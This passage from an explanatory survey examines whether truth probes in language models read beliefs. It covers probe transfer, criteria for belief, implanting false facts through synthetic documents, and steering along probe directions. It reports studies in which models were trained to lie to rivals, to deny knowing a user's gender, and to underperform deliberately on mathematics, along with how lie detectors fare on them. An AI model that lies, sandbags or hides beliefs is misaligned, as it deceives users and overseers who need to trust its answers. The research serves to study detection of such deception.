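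The failures to transfer are stronger evidence, and training on several tasks at once did not eliminate them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe specialized for it. A probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the specialized ones, but this doesn't require a shared truth direction. If correct answers stand out along (1, 0) in recall and along (0, 1) in arithmetic, a probe along (1, 1) can work for both. Adding up the seven specialized probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks.

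These probes predict whether the model has made a mistake, and the signs of a mistake may differ between arithmetic and history. Probes that judge whether a given statement is true seem to transfer better. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. A sum of separate directions, one for each kind, can't explain this, because each probe was trained on only one kind.

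The same probes did little better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting "sycophantic lies", in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. An expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its estimate instead of lying. In those cases, a truth probe should not flag the answer.

Bao and colleagues report the most encouraging results on question answering. They trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for exam questions, trivia, questions about a passage and summaries of news articles. The probes worked on all of these, but their performance varied with the prompt and the type of probe. On the exam questions, they did better than probes trained on those questions. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the probes performed almost the same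 whether all five were correct or only the first two.

They also used a probe to filter trivia answers. The model was right 55.3% of the time, and 64.1% of the answers that the probe accepted were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, including about 93% of the correct ones and about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe did transfer to trivia, but it missed most errors. This result is also compatible with the failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because trivia relies on factual recall, like the statements in the training data.

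### When the probe fails but the information remains

A frozen probe can fail completely in a new context even though the activations still contain the truth value. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
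|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained only on allies could learn either the bit or the required answer, because the two are identical for allies. They are opposites for rivals, so a probe that learned the required answer would label true statements false and false statements true. Training only on affirmative statements causes the same ambiguity.

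Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival prompts. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a tester may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying. But its success shows that the model still represented the bit.

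The probe might only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt could read the stated bit by layer 4, but on the comparison prompts it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay suggests that the model computed the bit, although the models in this version lied only some of the time.

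A frozen probe can be safer than one retrained for each context. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions for dealing with rivals and trained a new probe on the ally prompts for each. The AUROCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the representation of truth. A single frozen probe scored at least 0.875 with all 14. For one instruction, the retrained and frozen probes both classified every new ally prompt correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rival prompts. Frozen probes did worse in another test. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the version with the comparison, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 for the reward-trained Gemma model, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results from both frozen and retrained probes.

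## What passing or failing the test shows about belief

Consistent verdicts may or may not express a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding how belief-like an internal representation is:

| Standard | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings mostly match the facts on questions the model should be able to answer | A direction that places Paris in Japan as readily as in France |
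| Coherence | The readings obey the rules of logic and probability, cover compound statements and survive rewording | Different verdicts on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works for all subjects | A direction that points from false to true for cities and from true to false for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | A direction that researchers can reverse without changing any answers |

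All four criteria come in degrees. A probe can be right about 80% or 95% of statements, work for three subjects or thirty, and read a feature that affects the output slightly or strongly. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the better a representation meets the criteria, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets them well enough.

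The standards are partly practical, since many accounts of belief don't require any particular internal state. We can infer people's beliefs from their choices. For example, someone who prefers a dollar if P is true to a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money, but researchers can inspect and change its activations. Practical considerations also affect what counts as uniform. If the truth values of compound statements always appear in later layers, a method that reads those layers for compound statements still works for both simple and compound statements.

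Accuracy alone can't show that a model represents truth, because testers can only measure it on settled questions, where truth coincides with "accepted by scientists". Testers can check coherence without settled questions. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak by itself, because "true in some other possible world", "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify" also satisfy it.

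Two of these examples would fail a thorough test. Neither "The number of stars is even" nor its negation is easy to verify, so a probe for "true and easy to verify" would reject both. A probe for what most people believe can accept two statements and reject their conjunction, because if 60% of people believe A and 60% believe B, as few as 20% may believe both. But a probe for what is true in another possible world, like that of the novel about a colony on Mars, would pass every test of coherence.

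### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all. Such standards apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but they don't apply to a toaster.

On one account, what the test shows about belief depends on how the model was trained. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. On this account, a base model's internal states are correct if they help predict the training text, whether or not they are true. Even if they represented the world accurately, that would only be a means of prediction, so they wouldn't be beliefs. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a base model that fails the test by accepting both a statement and its negation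 may be doing exactly what its training rewards. Training for truthfulness makes truth a further aim of the internal states, which then ought to be coherent.

The argument about base models is questionable. If beliefs could evolve because they help organisms reproduce, it isn't obvious why a model couldn't form beliefs because they help it predict text. Training for truthfulness is also limited, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true.

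For models that do aim at truth, the argument for coherence relies on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives "It will rain" a probability of 0.70 and "It will not rain" 0.40. The squared errors add up to 0.25 if it rains (0.3² + 0.4²) and 0.85 if it doesn't (0.7² + 0.6²). With probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the totals would be lower in both cases, at 0.245 and 0.845. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

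To apply this result, we need to know how strongly a model believes a statement. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the total probability of replies that agree by the total probability of replies that agree or disagree. If 0.6 of the probability is on agreement, 0.2 on disagreement and 0.2 on evasive replies, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula doesn't force the values for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can fail the test. They point out that the formula doesn't work for models that lie.

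Most assistants have had both kinds of training, so an inconsistency could be either a failure of rationality or a faithful imitation of inconsistent text. Researchers could distinguish the two by pre-training a model on text whose inconsistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues did this in related work and found that the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms affect the model, but a model that only reproduced the statistics of that text would show the same pattern.

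### Explaining a failure

When a model or a probe fails a consistency test, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept or the relevant fact | It fails in every wording and on practical tasks that need the concept, and probes trained on labelled examples do no better than guessing |
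| The model misreads the sentence | The contradiction disappears in a clearer wording, and the original answers are consistent under another reading |
| The model holds inconsistent beliefs | The contradiction survives clear wording and repetition, and each of the two answers also guides the model in other tasks |
| The probe reads something else | The model's own answers are consistent, or a probe trained on more varied statements succeeds on the same activations |

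Claude Opus 4.7's answers to "Is it not correct that…?" are an example of misreading, since most of them were right if the model took the question as a request for agreement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe caused the reversed readings, since a direction fitted to both affirmative and negated statements ranked the negated ones well.

Testers have to vary the subject as well as the wording to show that a model lacks a concept. A model that fails on negated statements about Bokaro may simply not know where Bokaro is. In that case it will also fail on plain statements about Bokaro, but it may judge negated statements about Paris correctly. A model that doesn't understand negation will judge plain statements about both cities correctly and fail on the negated ones, however they are worded.

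Inconsistent beliefs are the hardest of the four to establish, because a tester has to exclude the other three and then show that both beliefs have effects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it follows an inverse square law. The model then used the cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. This could be a real inconsistency, although asking the model to find what is false in a text also hints that the text contains an error.

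People contradict themselves too. Someone may believe that a meeting is on Tuesday and also that it is on the 5th, without noticing that the 5th is a Wednesday. We would still say they have beliefs about the meeting. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a language model need only be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. One contradiction is therefore weak evidence against belief, and the rate of contradiction matters more. A system that answered at random would give a statement and its negation the same verdict half the time.

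### Explaining a pass

A probe that passes may be tracking the truth, common belief, the view of a character in the prompt, or a coherent falsehood. "Paris is in France" is likely to count as true under all four, so a tester needs statements on which they differ. Common misconceptions can be used to distinguish truth from common belief. To check whether the probe tracks a character's view, the tester can change the speaker and keep the statement the same. A coherent falsehood is harder to detect because the tester can find it only by comparing the probe's outputs with the facts.

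If a model holds a false belief, a probe that reads the belief correctly will disagree with the facts. That disagreement could therefore mean that the probe has failed or that the model is mistaken. Researchers can study the difference by giving a model a falsehood they chose and testing how the model treats it.

### False facts that resemble knowledge

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in language models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was a direct edit of the weights, which worked poorly. The third was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described a world in which the falsehood was true. These were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

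One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues requested code for a smart oven, asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens and had the model estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether the model would defend it, they warned the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Then they looked at the activations:

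| Test | False fact in the prompt | False fact from training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model apply it in related tasks? | mostly | mostly |
| Does it survive a challenge? | often not | mostly |
| Does an ordinary truth probe accept it? | mostly | mostly |
| Does a probe trained to expose false facts accept it? | rarely | only the most plausible ones |

The ordinary probe was trained on 200 general knowledge questions. Slocum and colleagues counted a success only when it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. A probe can therefore confidently accept one answer, reject a competing one, and be wrong about both. The probe did this even for facts in the prompt, which the model often abandoned under pressure. This suggests that the probe can't distinguish a settled belief from a claim the model is only going along with.

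For the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that were not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on that fact. The probes identified most of the false facts from training documents as false, but missed all the false reports of events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had no information contradicting the false reports of later events and had often treated them as plausible before they were implanted, so there was little existing knowledge to overwrite.

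Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can separate a false fact from true ones even when the model does not disbelieve it. They found that the stricter probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, which may have affected how the model represented the implanted facts. Including true implanted facts controls for some such differences, but not all.

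A version of Qwen3-32B with implanted facts also kept them about equally often however long it reasoned before answering, up to 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. By most of the behavioural tests, the model had a false belief, and the ordinary probe may have detected that belief correctly.

### Changing the activations to test for use

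None of the consistency tests can show that a model uses the representation a probe reads. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which it had to label TRUE or FALSE after two solved examples. They scaled each direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one. They then added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

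Their measure is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that the change closes. Suppose the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.4. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones, or the reverse:

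| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated cities, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Plain and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Plain and negated cities, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

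In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, directions found using statements about cities changed the models' verdicts on translations of Spanish words, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one subject. Directions from the three methods classified the translations about equally well, but their effects differed greatly in the smaller model. A direction can therefore classify well even if the model hardly uses it. Logistic regression, for example, may tilt its direction to cancel out an unrelated feature, which improves classification but moves it away from the direction that represents truth.

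The direction in the last row had a large effect even though it didn't come from true and false statements. Likely translations are nearly always the true ones, so the experiment can't fully separate likelihood from truth.

A belief should also affect more than a TRUE or FALSE verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should stop the model from recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Schouten and colleagues came closer to this when they shifted a premise and changed the probability of what followed from it, though only modestly. Even the more demanding test requires some knowledge of the model's aims, because a deceptive model also benefits from true beliefs but will use them differently.

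### Several directions with the same effect

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found that up to five perpendicular directions can control a model's verdicts. They searched for directions that satisfy three conditions. Adding one to a false statement should make the model answer "Yes", removing it from a true statement should make the model answer "No", and neither should have much effect on unrelated tasks. All mixtures of these directions with positive weights form a cone. They drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing one changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, in percent:

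| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In Gemma 2 9B, one direction in each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and the others were perpendicular to that difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that truth has several components, such as certainty or knowledge of a particular subject, but they haven't identified any of them.

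A simpler explanation is that the directions only make the models more inclined to agree. Such directions would satisfy the conditions just as well as directions for truth, because "Yes" was always the right answer to a true statement in the prompts and "No" to a false one. Without restrictions on the output, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions aren't tied to two English words, but a tendency to agree wouldn't be either. Asking "Is this statement false?" would separate the two explanations, because adding a truth direction should then produce "No", while adding an agreement direction should still produce "Yes".

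Yu and colleagues optimized the directions to change the answers, so high rates show that a model can be controlled in this way, but not that the unaltered model relies on all five directions.

A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the output, and a tester could mistake that disruption for evidence that the model uses the direction being tested. Control directions help rule this out. In *The Confidence Manifold*, steering Qwen2-7B along a learned correctness direction changed the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes each way. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, and neither change was statistically significant. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that perpendicular directions also changed a noticeable share of yes/no answers, although the probe's direction had more effect.

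### Information that a probe can read but steering can't exploit

Some probes are highly accurate even though steering along their direction has little effect. In the game where a model lies to rivals about a secret bit, Jayabahu could read the bit perfectly from the activations. Adding the probe's direction at strengths up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. This is weak evidence that the model ignores the bit, because the additions were small and the model's training had rewarded it for lying every time.

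Whether steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction that could make models refuse to answer, but pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. A model can always open with a refusal, but to answer correctly it needs a specific fact, which a push along a general direction can't supply. Steering may therefore work for true/false verdicts and fail for open questions, even if the model uses the same representation for both.

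In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one domain steered answers much better than general ones. So the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity may not best meet the standard of use.

A probe's success doesn't even show that a model has learned the feature. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrated this with a small network that had random weights and received two hidden coordinates in scrambled form. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly. To distinguish this from a learned representation, they reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain. With 1,024 units, the share was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights.

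Their other experiments used image models, and the result doesn't carry over directly to truth. A network with random weights has no information about where Paris is, and when Bao and colleagues gave a language model random weights, truth probes did little better than guessing. But random processing can combine features that are already there. If a model stores whether two names go together and whether the sentence contains "not", enough random combinations of the two will let a linear probe read the truth value, even if the model never uses it.

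### Models that hide a belief

The most direct test of a belief detector uses a model that believes one thing and says another. Cooney, Africa and Irving built such a test in *Did you lie?* (2026). They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green may now believe that the sky is green, or may have learned only to say so.

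Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some, for example, treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. The models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in the final answer. The researchers discarded examples in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

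The models had also learned from written reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues checked whether the belief affected new tasks. The form of French adjectives and participles can depend on the speaker's gender, so a translation into French can show what a model assumes about the user. On tasks of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.5 showed the intended assumption in 60% of cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

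They tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of yes/no answers to unrelated questions. The Apollo probe learned from statements made under honest and deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers the question "Did you lie?". They compared the detectors on models that a prompt had told to lie and on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5:

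| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it so that 1% of ordinary assistant replies would count as lies. At that threshold, the Apollo probe did little better than guessing on the trained models, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies above honest answers. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise balanced accuracy to about 0.68, still well below 0.85.

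The detectors also failed for different reasons. When a prompt gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they were poor at detecting this kind of lie in general. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The detectors measure signs of lying rather than the truth value of the hidden belief, so these results don't show that the beliefs were missing from the activations.

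A separate model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours this method. Also, a model prompted to lie may temporarily adopt the false belief as part of playing a role, and then its answer isn't a lie.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence. They also note that any test of this kind involves a circularity, because researchers can't show that a model is lying without first showing what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test could include only models whose beliefs were visible somewhere, so the detectors might do even worse on a model that also kept its belief out of its written reasoning.
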